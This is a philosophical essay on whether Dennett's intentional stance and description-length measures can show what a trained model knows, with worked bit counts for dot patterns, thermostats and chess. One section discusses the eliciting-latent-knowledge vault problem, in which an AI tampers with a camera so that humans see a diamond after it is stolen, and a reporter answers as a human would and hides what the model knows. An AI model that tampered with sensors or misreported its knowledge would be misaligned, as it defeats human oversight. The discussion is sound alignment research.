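# Real patterns and the intentional stance as tests of what a model knows

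## Stances, description length and what it means to say a model knows something

A machine-learning model acquires its abilities through training, in which a procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit a body of data. The trained model may forecast the weather, play a board game or answer questions about geography, often correctly, although nobody wrote the relevant facts into it. An engineer can check whether a conventional database contains the capital of Australia by looking up the entry. A trained model has no such entry, only its parameters and the numerical activity they produce on a given input. So when it answers "Canberra", it is unclear whether it knows that Canberra is the capital or merely produces the right word.

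The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed an account of belief that may offer a way to approach such questions without first deciphering the parameters. He held that a system has beliefs when treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour reliably, and far more economically than a description of its physics would. He wrote about people, animals and the chess computers of his day, but his account is not restricted to brains. Information theory provides an exact measure of how economical a description is, so one can ask how much shorter the description of a particular system's behaviour becomes when the system is treated as a believer. It is a separate question whether a shorter description justifies saying that a model *knows* something.

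### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, that a person playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For a chess computer, this means following the effects of a typed move through every component until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but Dennett called it "a pointless and herculean labor" because the machine has too many physical variables for anyone to calculate. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, they can predict that an unplugged computer will not make a move without knowing anything about chess.

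Someone taking the design stance ignores the physical details and predicts the system's behavior from what its makers built or trained it to do, assuming it works as designed. A person who has the chess program can follow its instructions on paper and arrive at the move. The predictor can choose how detailed the description is, so its smallest parts may be routines that generate strategies, multipliers and dividers, or single transistors. At each level the predictor assumes that every part does its job, and the prediction fails if one does not.

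Dennett observed that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent can still work out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the machine to make it. This is the intentional stance, which treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Its predictions depend on what information the opponent takes the machine to have, which certainly includes the positions of the pieces and might also include the fact that this opponent cannot see four moves ahead. These predictions are riskier than design-stance predictions because they depend on the program being well designed as well as on the machine working. A weakness in the program can falsify them without warning, but they come true often enough to be useful.

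At this stage Dennett did not claim that the computer really believes anything. His definition required only that ascribing beliefs and desires should explain and predict what the system does, and he let others speak of "belief-analogues" if they preferred, since the calculation is the same either way. He did insist that possessing information is more than storing it. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English possesses its information only in a weak sense, whereas the chess computer must be able to use its information to select a move. The same distinction applies to trained models, where finding information inside a network is often easier than showing that the network uses it.

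### From successful prediction to belief

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in steps in *True Believers*. An observer first decides to treat the object as a rational agent. The observer then works out which beliefs the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, the observer predicts that the object will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

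Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A person in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but ordinarily has no interest in it, so an observer who follows the rule attributes no belief about it. False beliefs require a special history, such as a lie from a trusted informant, and that history consists mainly of true beliefs. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is ideally rational, believing everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicting itself, and then lowers this standard as the system's behavior requires.

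Dennett built a thesis on this procedure that goes well beyond what he had claimed in 1971. He now held that to be a believer just is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. To believe a particular proposition *p* is to be a system whose best (most predictive) interpretation includes *p* as a belief. No further inner fact is needed. He thought it quite likely that brains contain sentence-like structures, but he regarded this as a separate empirical hypothesis that one could doubt without doubting that people have beliefs. On his view, an internal state counts as a representation only through its role in regulating behaviour.

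One objection to the intentional strategy is that it works on everything. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replied that the strategy gives us no new predictive power in this case, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could compute every human movement from physics would have no use for talk of beliefs, which makes belief look like a product of the observer's limitations. Dennett answered that such Martians would miss something objective. They might predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, yet fail to see that indefinitely many other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers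 can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact.

The answer to Nozick seems right, but the reply about the lectern is less secure. It relies on "predictive power that we lacked before", which depends on what we happened to know, and the answer to Nozick was meant to remove this kind of relativity to observers. The account needs a measure of economy that does not depend on anyone's prior knowledge. Dennett later made compression the mark of a real pattern, and information theory provides such a measure.

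### Description length

Any regularity in data makes it possible to describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a sequence of 10,000 binary digits made of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. Listing the digits takes 10,000 bits, while a one-line program that prints them has 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits per character.

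Now suppose that 20 of the digits, scattered through the sequence, differ from what the rule predicts. The program alone no longer reproduces the data, but one can add a list of corrections. Fourteen bits are enough to identify any one of the 10,000 positions, so the list takes 280 bits, and a further 14 bits state how many corrections there are. The total is 344 + 14 + 280 = 638 bits, still a small fraction of 10,000. A description of this form is a two-part code, with one part for the rule and one for the exceptions. In general, the description length of a hypothesis *H* for data *D* is

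L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to state the data with its help. The minimum description length principle recommends the hypothesis for which the sum is smallest. One could always write the 20 exceptions into the rule itself and so shorten the second part to nothing, but the first part would grow accordingly.

Here, better prediction amounts to shorter description. If a hypothesis gives an outcome probability P, the ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for that outcome, which is one bit for a probability of a half and ten bits for 1 in 1,024. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, stating the next move takes five bits without any theory of the opponent. If assuming that the opponent is rational narrows the choice to six equally likely moves, it takes about 2.6 bits. The intentional stance then saves about 2.4 bits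 a move, but the description must also include, once, the goals of chess and a way of ranking moves. The saving on a single move would not make up for that extra length, though the saving over thousands of games might. The intentional stance saves nothing for the lectern, whatever anyone already knew about lecterns, because "It stays where it is" describes the behaviour completely, and adding a belief and a desire makes the description longer without removing any errors.

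The measure is also awkward because lengths depend on the code. If the sequence above had 689 exceptions, listing their 14-bit positions would push the total just past 10,000 bits, and the rule would appear to save nothing. A more efficient code needs only about 3,600 bits for the same number of exceptions, so the rule does save bits. Grünwald finds the greater difficulty in L(H), since the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. For general-purpose programming languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed constant, however long the data, but with little data that constant may decide the outcome. The problem is worse for attributions of belief, because there is no agreed code for "it wants to protect its queen". It seems fair to trust large differences in length between a physical and an intentional description, and to be suspicious of small ones.

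Researchers also apply two-part codes to neural networks themselves, treating the parameters as the rule and the training labels as the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires rounding the parameters to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts. Such work measures how well a network compresses its training data, whereas Dennett's test concerns how well an observer's description compresses the network's behaviour. A network might therefore compress its data well even if no short description in terms of beliefs fits its behaviour.

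### Belief, knowledge and the looser use of "knows"

The intentional stance is a method for attributing beliefs, but knowledge requires more than belief. The belief must at least be true, and it must be connected to the fact, not by accident. Dennett sometimes doesn't distinguish knowledge from belief. He writes that exposure to a thing is normally sufficient "for knowing (or having true beliefs)" about it, and that a chess computer declines to take a knight because it knows that it would lose a rook.

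A model might name the largest city whenever it is asked for a country's capital. It would be right about France (Paris) and wrong about Turkey (Istanbul). An observer could predict its answers perfectly, and in very few bits, by attributing to it the belief that a country's capital is always its largest city. On this interpretation, the model also believes that Paris is the capital of France, which is true. But few people would say that the model knows this, since it would have given the same answer if the French government had long ago moved to Lyon. So a highly economical interpretation can establish that a model has a true belief without settling whether it has knowledge. Philosophers disagree about exactly how a belief must be connected to a fact to count as knowledge, but here it is enough to require that the model is not right by luck.

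People who work with models often use "knows" without any of this in mind. They may mean that the model usually gives the right answer when asked, or that a probe recovers the fact. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information off the network's internal activations. A successful probe may show only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model can use it.

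### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses a problem that depends heavily on what it means to say a model knows something. It describes an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One component, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The system carries out actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some of these actions might tamper with the camera, so that it goes on showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. A predictor that forecasts this footage correctly seems to know about the tampering, because it could hardly do so otherwise once the camera no longer shows the room. The problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor knows, when people can check its answers only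 in easy cases. In those cases, a reporter that directly translates the predictor's own representations (a direct translator) may give the same answers as one that answers as a person watching the footage would (a human simulator).

In this statement of the problem, a reporter fails if it gives an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks and say they have no formal definition of knowledge, so they give informal criteria. One is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation lowers the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This partly captures the non-accidental connection that knowledge requires, and it excludes information that the model stores but does not use. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that the criteria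 are necessary, or that anyone can test for them in an arbitrary model, and they leave the final decision to human judgement.

That is a reasonable policy for finding flaws in proposed training methods, where one can stipulate a predictor that obviously knows about the theft, but it gives little help to someone with an actual network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Such a mapping is hard to check without some account of what the AI's model contains.

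Dennett's test is a candidate for that account, and how good a candidate it is depends on three questions. The first is whether compression is enough. The largest-city model suggests that a description in terms of beliefs can be very short and very accurate even when the underlying mechanism falls well short of knowledge, and some mechanisms whose behaviour compresses just as well may fall short of belief too. The second is which description to accept when several compress the same behaviour but attribute different beliefs to the system. The shortest description, though the natural choice, may not be the one that tracks what the system represents. The third is what to say about knowledge that behaviour does not show. A model might store a fact that never affects anything it does, or use a fact while behaving as if it lacked it. Anyone who infers beliefs from behaviour must either deny that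 the model knows the fact or look for evidence other than behaviour.

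## Dennett's dot patterns and the two interpreters of one person

Even if talk of beliefs shortens the description of someone's behaviour, the beliefs might be only a convenience. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point with no matter in it, yet physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. Dennett also gave an example of a point that is just as precisely defined but useless, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. He wanted to show that beliefs are more like the centre of gravity than the sock centre, and he began with a simpler case, pictures made of dots.

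### Six frames of dots

Each of the six pictures, or frames, has 900 black or white dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program printed all six. It fills each row with ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars, a pattern Dennett called "bar code". Random noise then changes some of the dots, and only the amount of noise differs between frames. Frame D is almost clean, frames A and C have 25% noise, and in frame F nobody can see any bars.

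Suppose someone wants to transmit a frame exactly. The bit map, which lists the colour of every dot, takes 900 bits and works equally well for any frame. Frame D can be sent in fewer bits as the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. Dennett relied on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if nothing appreciably shorter than the series will reproduce it. A pattern exists in some data, and is real, if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

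The sum is easy to do. Let the rule cost 40 bits, which is about enough to state the row length, the width of a bar, the starting colour and the noise rate in a language designed for dot pictures. Take 25% noise to mean that a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour. An ideal code then spends 2 bits on each wrong dot and about 0.415 bits on each right one, and so 225 × 2 + 675 × 0.415, or 730 bits, on the whole frame. In general, if a fraction p of the dots is wrong, the total is

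40 + 900 × H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Noise | Exceptions (bits) | Total with the rule | Compared with the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 113 | 787 shorter |
| 10% | 422 | 462 | 438 shorter |
| 25% | 730 | 770 | 130 shorter |
| 33% | 823 | 863 | 37 shorter |
| 40% | 874 | 914 | 14 longer |
| 50% | 900 | 940 | 40 longer |

At 50% noise, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so the rule gives the receiver no information and the sender has wasted 40 bits on it. This fits Dennett's remark that a description of frame F as bar code would on average be slightly longer than the bit map.

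The row for 40% is more awkward. The dots still follow the bars more often than not, but stating the rule takes more bits than it saves, so by this description there is no bar code in the frame. With ten such frames, the sender states the rule only once, and the total is about 8,779 bits against 9,000. Bar code is then real in the ten frames together, though the program and the noise rate are the same. Dennett described a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger world of data. Perhaps the pattern belongs to that larger world, but then we can't always tell from a single frame whether it is there.

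The phrase "whether or not anyone can concoct it" also has a consequence Dennett did not draw. His noise came from a computer's pseudo-random number generator, which, as he observed in a footnote, is a short routine whose output anyone can reproduce from its description. The printing program, the generator and its starting value would therefore reproduce frame F exactly. If together they take fewer than 900 bits, frame F contains a real pattern after all, although it isn't bar code and nobody would find it by looking. That fits badly with his other claim, that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition.

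The criterion is still selective. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames and fewer than 2⁸⁹¹ descriptions of 890 bits or less, so in any one language fewer than one frame in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than the bit map. Finding a short description shows that there is a pattern, but failing to find one shows very little, because no procedure can work out the length of the shortest description for arbitrary data.

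### Jones and Brown

People differ in the patterns they can pick out. Dennett pointed out that hardly anyone could tell frame B from a random string if it were rewritten in hexadecimal digits, and that creatures with other senses might see patterns that we miss. On his view, the patterns would still be there. He then asked what happens when two people find different patterns in the same data and bet on what comes next.

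Jones bets on the bar code pattern as it appears in frame E, where the noise is high. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is much more complicated. But he expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that his own pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his rule is so easy to use that he can place more bets.

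Suppose that Jones's error rate is 33%, and that both men bet at even odds and stake whatever share of their money makes it grow fastest. Each man's money then doubles, on average, once every 1/(1 − H(p)) bets, which is about every 1.4 bets for Brown and every 12 for Jones. To make money as fast, Jones has to place more than eight bets for every one of Brown's, which is possible if Brown's calculations are slow. Dennett thought that the choice between such patterns depends on things like how long the calculations take and how dangerous mistakes are, and that scientists make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

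Dennett departs here from the minimum description length principle, which selects only the description with the smallest total length. He counts every description shorter than the bit map as the description of a real pattern, so Jones and Brown can both be right. Jones's description takes 863 bits. Brown needs 258 bits for his exceptions, so his description is shorter than Jones's only if his rule takes fewer than 605 bits. If the rule takes 620, his total is 878, which is still shorter than the bit map. Dennett would then count both patterns as real, while the principle would select only Jones's description. If the rule takes more than 642 bits, Brown's description is no shorter than the bit map and fails to establish a real pattern in the frame, even though it gets 95% of the dots right. With more data, Brown's rule can be longer, as long as it continues to hold. Over ten frames, it could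 take almost 5,700 bits and his total would still be smaller than Jones's.

The principle also applies only to descriptions that someone has thought of. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, illustrates the principle with the string 0110111001101110. He counts one bit for each digit of a pattern and one for each digit that needs correcting. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the string takes 16, so he selects the 10-bit description. But the string is 01101110 written twice, which takes 8 bits and needs no corrections. Dennett would say that this pattern was there all along, even though a person choosing among the three listed candidates would have missed it.

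The choice between Jones and Brown matters little, because Brown accepts that the bars are there and uses a rule that adds further structure to them. Two interpretations of a person can conflict more seriously.

### Two readings of Ella

Dennett next supposed that Jones and Brown both interpret a woman called Ella from the intentional stance. The dots now stand for beliefs and desires, such as her view that she should bring her queen out early. Their interpretations have the same general shape but differ in places, because each idealises her in his own way. Dennett borrowed an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared speakers of the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches underneath.

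Such differences can matter a great deal. Brown may predict that Ella will decide to kill herself while Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett denied that Brown's interpretation must be the better one if he turns out to be right. Brown has made mistakes too, for instance about whether she would order steak or lobster, and he attributed them to noise, so Jones is no less principled when he does the same here. Each man may be right in some of the cases where they disagree, and there may be no pattern in these successes that would help either improve his interpretation.

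Description length gives the same result. If Jones had given Ella's decision a probability of 5% and Brown had given it 95%, encoding it would take 4.3 bits with Jones's prediction and less than 0.1 with Brown's. Jones makes up the difference as soon as Brown is equally confident and equally wrong about a lobster. Dennett's point still holds, but it is odd that a bit counts the same whether it concerns a dinner or a death. Anyone who wants an interpretation because of one crucial case needs more than a good average over all cases.

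Dennett agreed that the evidence would swing towards Brown in the last moments before Ella acted, and that enough detail might have allowed someone to predict the act earlier. But gathering this detail means dropping down to the design stance or the physical stance, and both interpreters had agreed to treat it as noise to make prediction easier. Dennett also thought that some readings can't be defended. Someone who insists that Ella took the bullets for chocolates in foil, and so didn't believe the gun was loaded, and who then explains her mistake by some further fantasy, has lost the argument. But he claimed that two interpretations might both be compact and reliable over the long run and still disagree about a crucial case, with no deeper fact to determine which describes her real beliefs.

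Dennett had made a similar claim about machines. Two people may agree on everything an artefact will do, yet interpret it as two different Turing machines (idealised computers that follow a fixed table of rules) and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He held that the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

### Whether there is a deeper fact

Jerry Fodor would have disagreed, because he held that beliefs are sentences in an inner language, physically present in the brain, and that behaviour reflects them with some noise added. Dennett's frames fit this picture, since the program that printed them contains a perfect set of bars. If Ella's head contains something similar, there is a fact about which interpretation is right, even if bets based on each do equally well.

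Dennett answered with a second set of frames, printed by a different process. It first scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced columns, with the density fading gradually to either side. It then repeatedly placed a small window, three dots high, at random on the picture and gave all the dots inside it the colour of the majority. Sharp bars gradually appeared, although no part of the process contained a sharp bar. Dennett and Paul Churchland thought that beliefs seem so definite for a comparable reason, because people report a much more complicated inner state in separate words.

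This shows that a neat pattern doesn't require a neat cause, but it doesn't show that Ella is like the second set of frames. Dennett recognised this, since he concluded only that Fodor's view went further than the evidence supported. So his claim that there is "no deeper fact" depends on what goes on inside her. Even the dots differ between the two processes, because the second often puts the edge of a bar a dot or so out of place.

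The other philosophers in Dennett's survey disagreed with him about different things. Donald Davidson accepted that several interpretations can be equally good, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thought the comparison too mild, because rival interpretations can also lead to different predictions. Richard Rorty thought the pattern was in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replied that people make money by betting on the patterns of everyday psychology, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on those of astrology. Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, after which people would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett considered this possible, but he thought nobody would give up the shorter description for one that predicted more but was nearly as long as the bit map.

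Experiments can partly address Fodor's question for a trained model, because engineers can record all of the model's internal activity. The vault problem has the same structure as Ella's case, since the direct translator and the human simulator may disagree only about the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assumed that in such a case one answer is right about what the predictor knows. Dennett's argument gives a reason to doubt that this is always true, but it can't show that the assumption is false for a particular predictor whose internal activity nobody has examined.

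### The language of description

The choice of language can decide whether a frame has a pattern. If the rule for bar code took 80 bits in some other language, the total at 33% noise would be 903 bits, and frame E would have no pattern under this description.

Dennett anticipated an extreme version of the problem, in which someone names the six frames A to F and transmits the single letter "F", which is far shorter than any bit map. He replied that a description must belong to an entirely general system, and that a system with a name for every possible frame would need 900 bits for some of them. But generality is not enough to exclude the trick. A code in which "1" means frame F and "0" means that the bit map of some other frame follows is also entirely general. It uses 901 bits for every other frame and one bit for frame F, which therefore counts as having a pattern. To exclude the trick,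 one must also forbid people to design the code after they have seen the data.

The bound on how far general-purpose languages can differ, known as the invariance theorem, limits the damage. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data x in a general-purpose language U. For any two such languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

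The proof is that a program in V also runs in U if it is preceded by an interpreter, written in U, that carries out V's instructions. The interpreter has a fixed length, and the same holds in the other direction, so c need be no larger than the longer of the two interpreters. A constant of a few thousand bits is negligible for a billion dots, but for 900 dots it exceeds the whole bit map, and whether there is any pattern at all may then depend on which of two reasonable languages is used. In the trick with frame F, an interpreter for the code, written in an ordinary language, must contain a description of frame F, so the constant includes the bits that the code seemed to save.

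If such a constant is only a few dozen bits, it makes little difference to the saving of 787 bits in the 1% frame, but it could wipe out the saving of 37 bits at 33%. An even smaller constant could affect the comparison between Jones and Brown's readings of Ella, because two readings that agree about almost everything will probably have almost the same length.

### The cost of the interpretation

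Some philosophers have therefore tried to strengthen Dennett's criterion. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse questions the step from compression to reality. Dennett treated a high-level model as a compressed record of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and Millhouse argues that the practice of data science does not straightforwardly support this view. In chess, for example, the prediction "She will take the rook" does not specify where her fingers will go, so nobody could recover the fine-grained record from it. The prediction helps compress a list of moves, but somebody must first turn physical events into moves.

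Millhouse proposes a way to measure the complexity of this step. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019) treats the interpretation of a physical system as a pair of functions. One assigns the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other assigns the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. The physical system must also match what the machine would have done under other conditions. Among interpretations that meet this requirement, Millhouse prefers the one that the shortest program can compute. *Really Real Patterns* (2021) extends the idea to patterns in general. Millhouse takes a pattern to be less real the more complicated the interpretation it requires. The Santa Fe Institute, where he then worked, illustrates this with a study, meant as a warning, in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated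 with taking another's social perspective.

Millhouse's criterion is an improvement on Dennett's sum. With an elaborate enough dictionary, one could translate a stone's successive temperatures into the moves of a chess game, which would then have a short description in terms of plans and threats. The dictionary would supply all the chess, and Dennett's sum does not obviously count it. The criterion also makes sense of the chocolates in foil, since that interpretation becomes longer with every excuse. It helps less with the original problem, because Jones and Brown read the same words and actions in much the same way and neither needs an elaborate dictionary, so their readings may be about equally simple. The length of an interpretation, like the length of a rule, also depends on the language used to write it.

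### Ladyman and Ross's conditions

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross used real patterns as a general account of what exists. They wanted to avoid both an explosion in the number of real patterns and Dennett's dependence on how much noise an observer will tolerate. Under their definition, which McAllister quotes in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), a real pattern must be projectible, meaning it supports predictions beyond the data in which someone found it. It must also have a model that encodes information about something in the data with less logical depth than the bit map. Logical depth is roughly the computing time that a shortest program needs. Finally, no physically possible device may be able to predict the same thing using another real pattern of lower depth.

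McAllister objects that the final clause leaves at most one real pattern in each set of data, whereas oceanographers find many in the height of the sea. Mean sea level is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because of uneven gravity, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, for reasons that include tides, winds and currents. It would be absurd to accept only one of these patterns. But the clause permits a milder reading, on which a pattern counts if it supports at least *some* prediction that no simpler pattern supports. The patterns due to gravity and tides both count on this reading, and so does Brown's addition to the bars. Jones and Brown's interpretations of Ella also both count, because each gets some cases right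 that the other gets wrong. So the added conditions either exclude too much or fail to settle the disagreement.

McAllister draws a more radical conclusion, that if any pattern in data is real then all of them are. Any data can be written as the sum of any pattern and a remainder, and something in the world must have caused each part. He also argues that economy is a poor guide to causes. If the cause of a pattern stays the same but other influences on the data change, a different pattern may give the shortest description. This happens with Dennett's dots, where bar code at 40% noise disappears from a single frame although the program is still printing it. Dennett could accept that, because his criterion concerns what the data allow someone to predict, not what produced them. But it doesn't follow that all patterns are equal. If someone picks an arbitrary pattern of 900 dots and lists the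 remainder, the description will usually take about 1,800 bits and won't help predict anything.

Ladyman's point about evidence in *Patterns All The Way Up* is more useful for the disagreement over Ella. He observes that the Game of Life, Dennett's favourite toy world, provides only one kind of data for identifying a pattern, whereas real objects can be detected in several independent ways. The last sceptics about atoms gave in when quite different methods yielded the same number of them. By this standard, if recordings of Ella's brain repeatedly matched Brown's reading where her behaviour was ambiguous, we would have a reason to prefer his reading, even if the two readings were equally long. Dennett would call this a move to a lower stance, but that is a reason to ignore the recordings only if the two interpreters wanted nothing more than convenient prediction.

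### A pattern in the perceiver's data

Dennett looked for patterns in the behaviour of a system that someone else observes, whereas Gładziejewski looks for them in the perceiver's own sensory data. He relies on the theory of predictive processing, which holds that the brain models the causes of its sensory signals, uses the model to predict the next signals, and revises it when the predictions fail. In doing so the brain minimises variational free energy, the sum of one term that grows as the brain departs from its prior expectations and another that grows as its model fits the signals less well. These terms correspond to the two parts of a description length. On this view, ordinary objects are patterns that the brain extracts to compress its input. A cat is such a pattern because the movement of its paws helps to predict the movement of its tail, but a collection of whiskers, pizza crust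 and dust is not.

This answers the question of language, at least for one perceiver. An ideal code uses fewer bits for hypotheses that the perceiver already finds probable, so the perceiver's expectations determine the code lengths. Two perceivers with different expectations can still find different patterns in the same signals, as Jones and Brown did. Gładziejewski also accepts that evolution and practical needs shape which model a brain starts with.

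Gładziejewski's account also implies that a door can be as real a pattern for a brain in a vat as it is for you. If that brain receives exactly the signals that yours receives as you open a door, the same model compresses them equally well. Gładziejewski welcomes this, because he claims only that perception captures the structure of the signals. The implication is harder to accept in an account of knowledge. In the vault, no pattern in the footage can distinguish a real diamond from a perfect fake on a rigged camera. If the predictor knows about the theft, it must have made some use of its other input, the proposed actions.

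## A thermostat and a chess program

A description in terms of beliefs can predict a system perfectly and still be no shorter than a mechanical one. The usual example is a household thermostat. An observer can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder than that and that closing a switch will warm it, or simply that it closes the switch below 20 degrees. Both descriptions predict every click, so neither needs a list of exceptions, and they differ only in the length of their rules. The mechanical rule needs one number and one comparison, and the intentional one adds to these a desire, two beliefs and the assumption that the thermostat acts on them.

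A more realistic thermostat doesn't change this. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and does nothing in between. McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. The mechanical rule now needs two numbers, the thresholds of 19 and 21 degrees, and so does the intentional description, which needs a setting of 20 and a tolerance of one.

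Even so, the thermostat passes Dennett's test for a real pattern, which requires only a description shorter than the bit map. A log that records once a minute whether the switch is open or closed takes 525,600 bits a year. Given the temperatures, a single rule can replace the whole log, whether or not it mentions beliefs, so attributing beliefs to the thermostat doesn't improve the compression.

### Beliefs for simple machines

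Dennett drew no line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that people merely find it useful to treat as if they did. The intentional strategy works at least somewhat on clams, on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even on lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best way to ground. But he thought a thermostat's beliefs are hardly about anything. The same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most one can say is that it believes some A is too F.

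He then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. The improved thermostat also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until its states could hardly be about anything except heat and the room it heats. On this account, a system comes to have beliefs about temperature by degrees, and the original thermostat is very near the bottom of the scale.

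McCarthy was more generous. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, whether or not it is useful. He conceded that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he found them convenient when the upstairs of his house became too hot. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was cold. It turned out that another controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Describing the possible faults in terms of believing and trying separates bad sensors from bad valves, though "the sensor reads too low" would have done the same.

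McCarthy also preferred the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for what a machine does, which ensures that a stone gets none. But this criterion only compares sets of beliefs with each other. The thermostat keeps its three beliefs because no smaller set accounts for the switch, and they are never compared with the rule about 19 and 21 degrees. He added, correctly, that the beliefs stay the same across all thermostats, whatever mechanism they use to measure temperature. But the rule does too, since it is a design-stance description that mentions temperature and leaves out the mechanism.

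In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy objected to requiring too much of a system before counting it as a believer. He compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense. The comparison is a good reason for a theory of belief to cover thermostats, but a weaker reason to say that a thermostat knows something, since a theory can include a limiting case where the description fits but is of no use.

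The thermostat's state usually matches the temperature, and not by accident, so it does quite well on the conditions that separate knowledge from mere true belief. But it is doubtful whether the thermostat has a belief at all.

### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) argued in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that intentional terms are legitimate only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. This condition excludes the thermostat. Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. This one rule covers all the behaviour, so there is no reason to mention what the creature wants or thinks.

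An animal might get food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to various smells and sounds. No stimulus or movement is common to every episode. The episodes are alike only in that the animal can do something to get food, and does it. Because animals make mistakes, Bennett widened this description to include situations that resemble, to the animal's senses, ones in which food is available.

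The condition can be expressed in bits. Suppose each pairing of a stimulus with a movement takes 40 bits to describe, and "it does what it thinks will bring it food" takes 400, including some account of the animal's senses. The intentional description is then shorter for any animal with more than ten such pairings. A thermostat has only two, so listing them is shorter. To use the intentional description, though, an observer must also know what would bring food in each situation, which is a great deal of knowledge. This knowledge adds nothing to the description's length only because the observer already has it.

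The intentional description also covers cases that no list contains. If the animal now has to dig for its food, the list of pairings gives no prediction, but an observer who thinks it is seeking food expects it to dig. Bennett asked what justifies this expectation, since the earlier successes might have been a coincidence. He gave two possible answers. Evolution may have kept a collection of mechanisms because they all bring in food, or the animal may have learned which movements bring in food. Training might justify similar predictions about a network, but it selects for low loss, and the mechanisms that survive may have nothing else in common.

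Bennett's condition also bears on error, and therefore on knowledge. If an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at bits of bark blown past by the wind, we could say that it mistakes bark for flies, or that it correctly believes each time that it is catching something small and dark. Bennett decides between these by looking at what else the animal does. If it catches flies by other methods and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it was after flies and made a mistake. A thermostat has no other behavior to check. If one hangs above a radiator and leaves the heat off in a cold room, we could say that it is wrong about the room or right about the air around it, and nothing else it does can settle which. Saying that it believes the room is warm therefore adds nothing to saying that its switch is open.

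This test is stricter than Dennett's because a description in terms of beliefs must be shorter than the best description without them, not just shorter than the bit map. It is also the better test for deciding whether to credit a system with beliefs.

### The saving on a chess move

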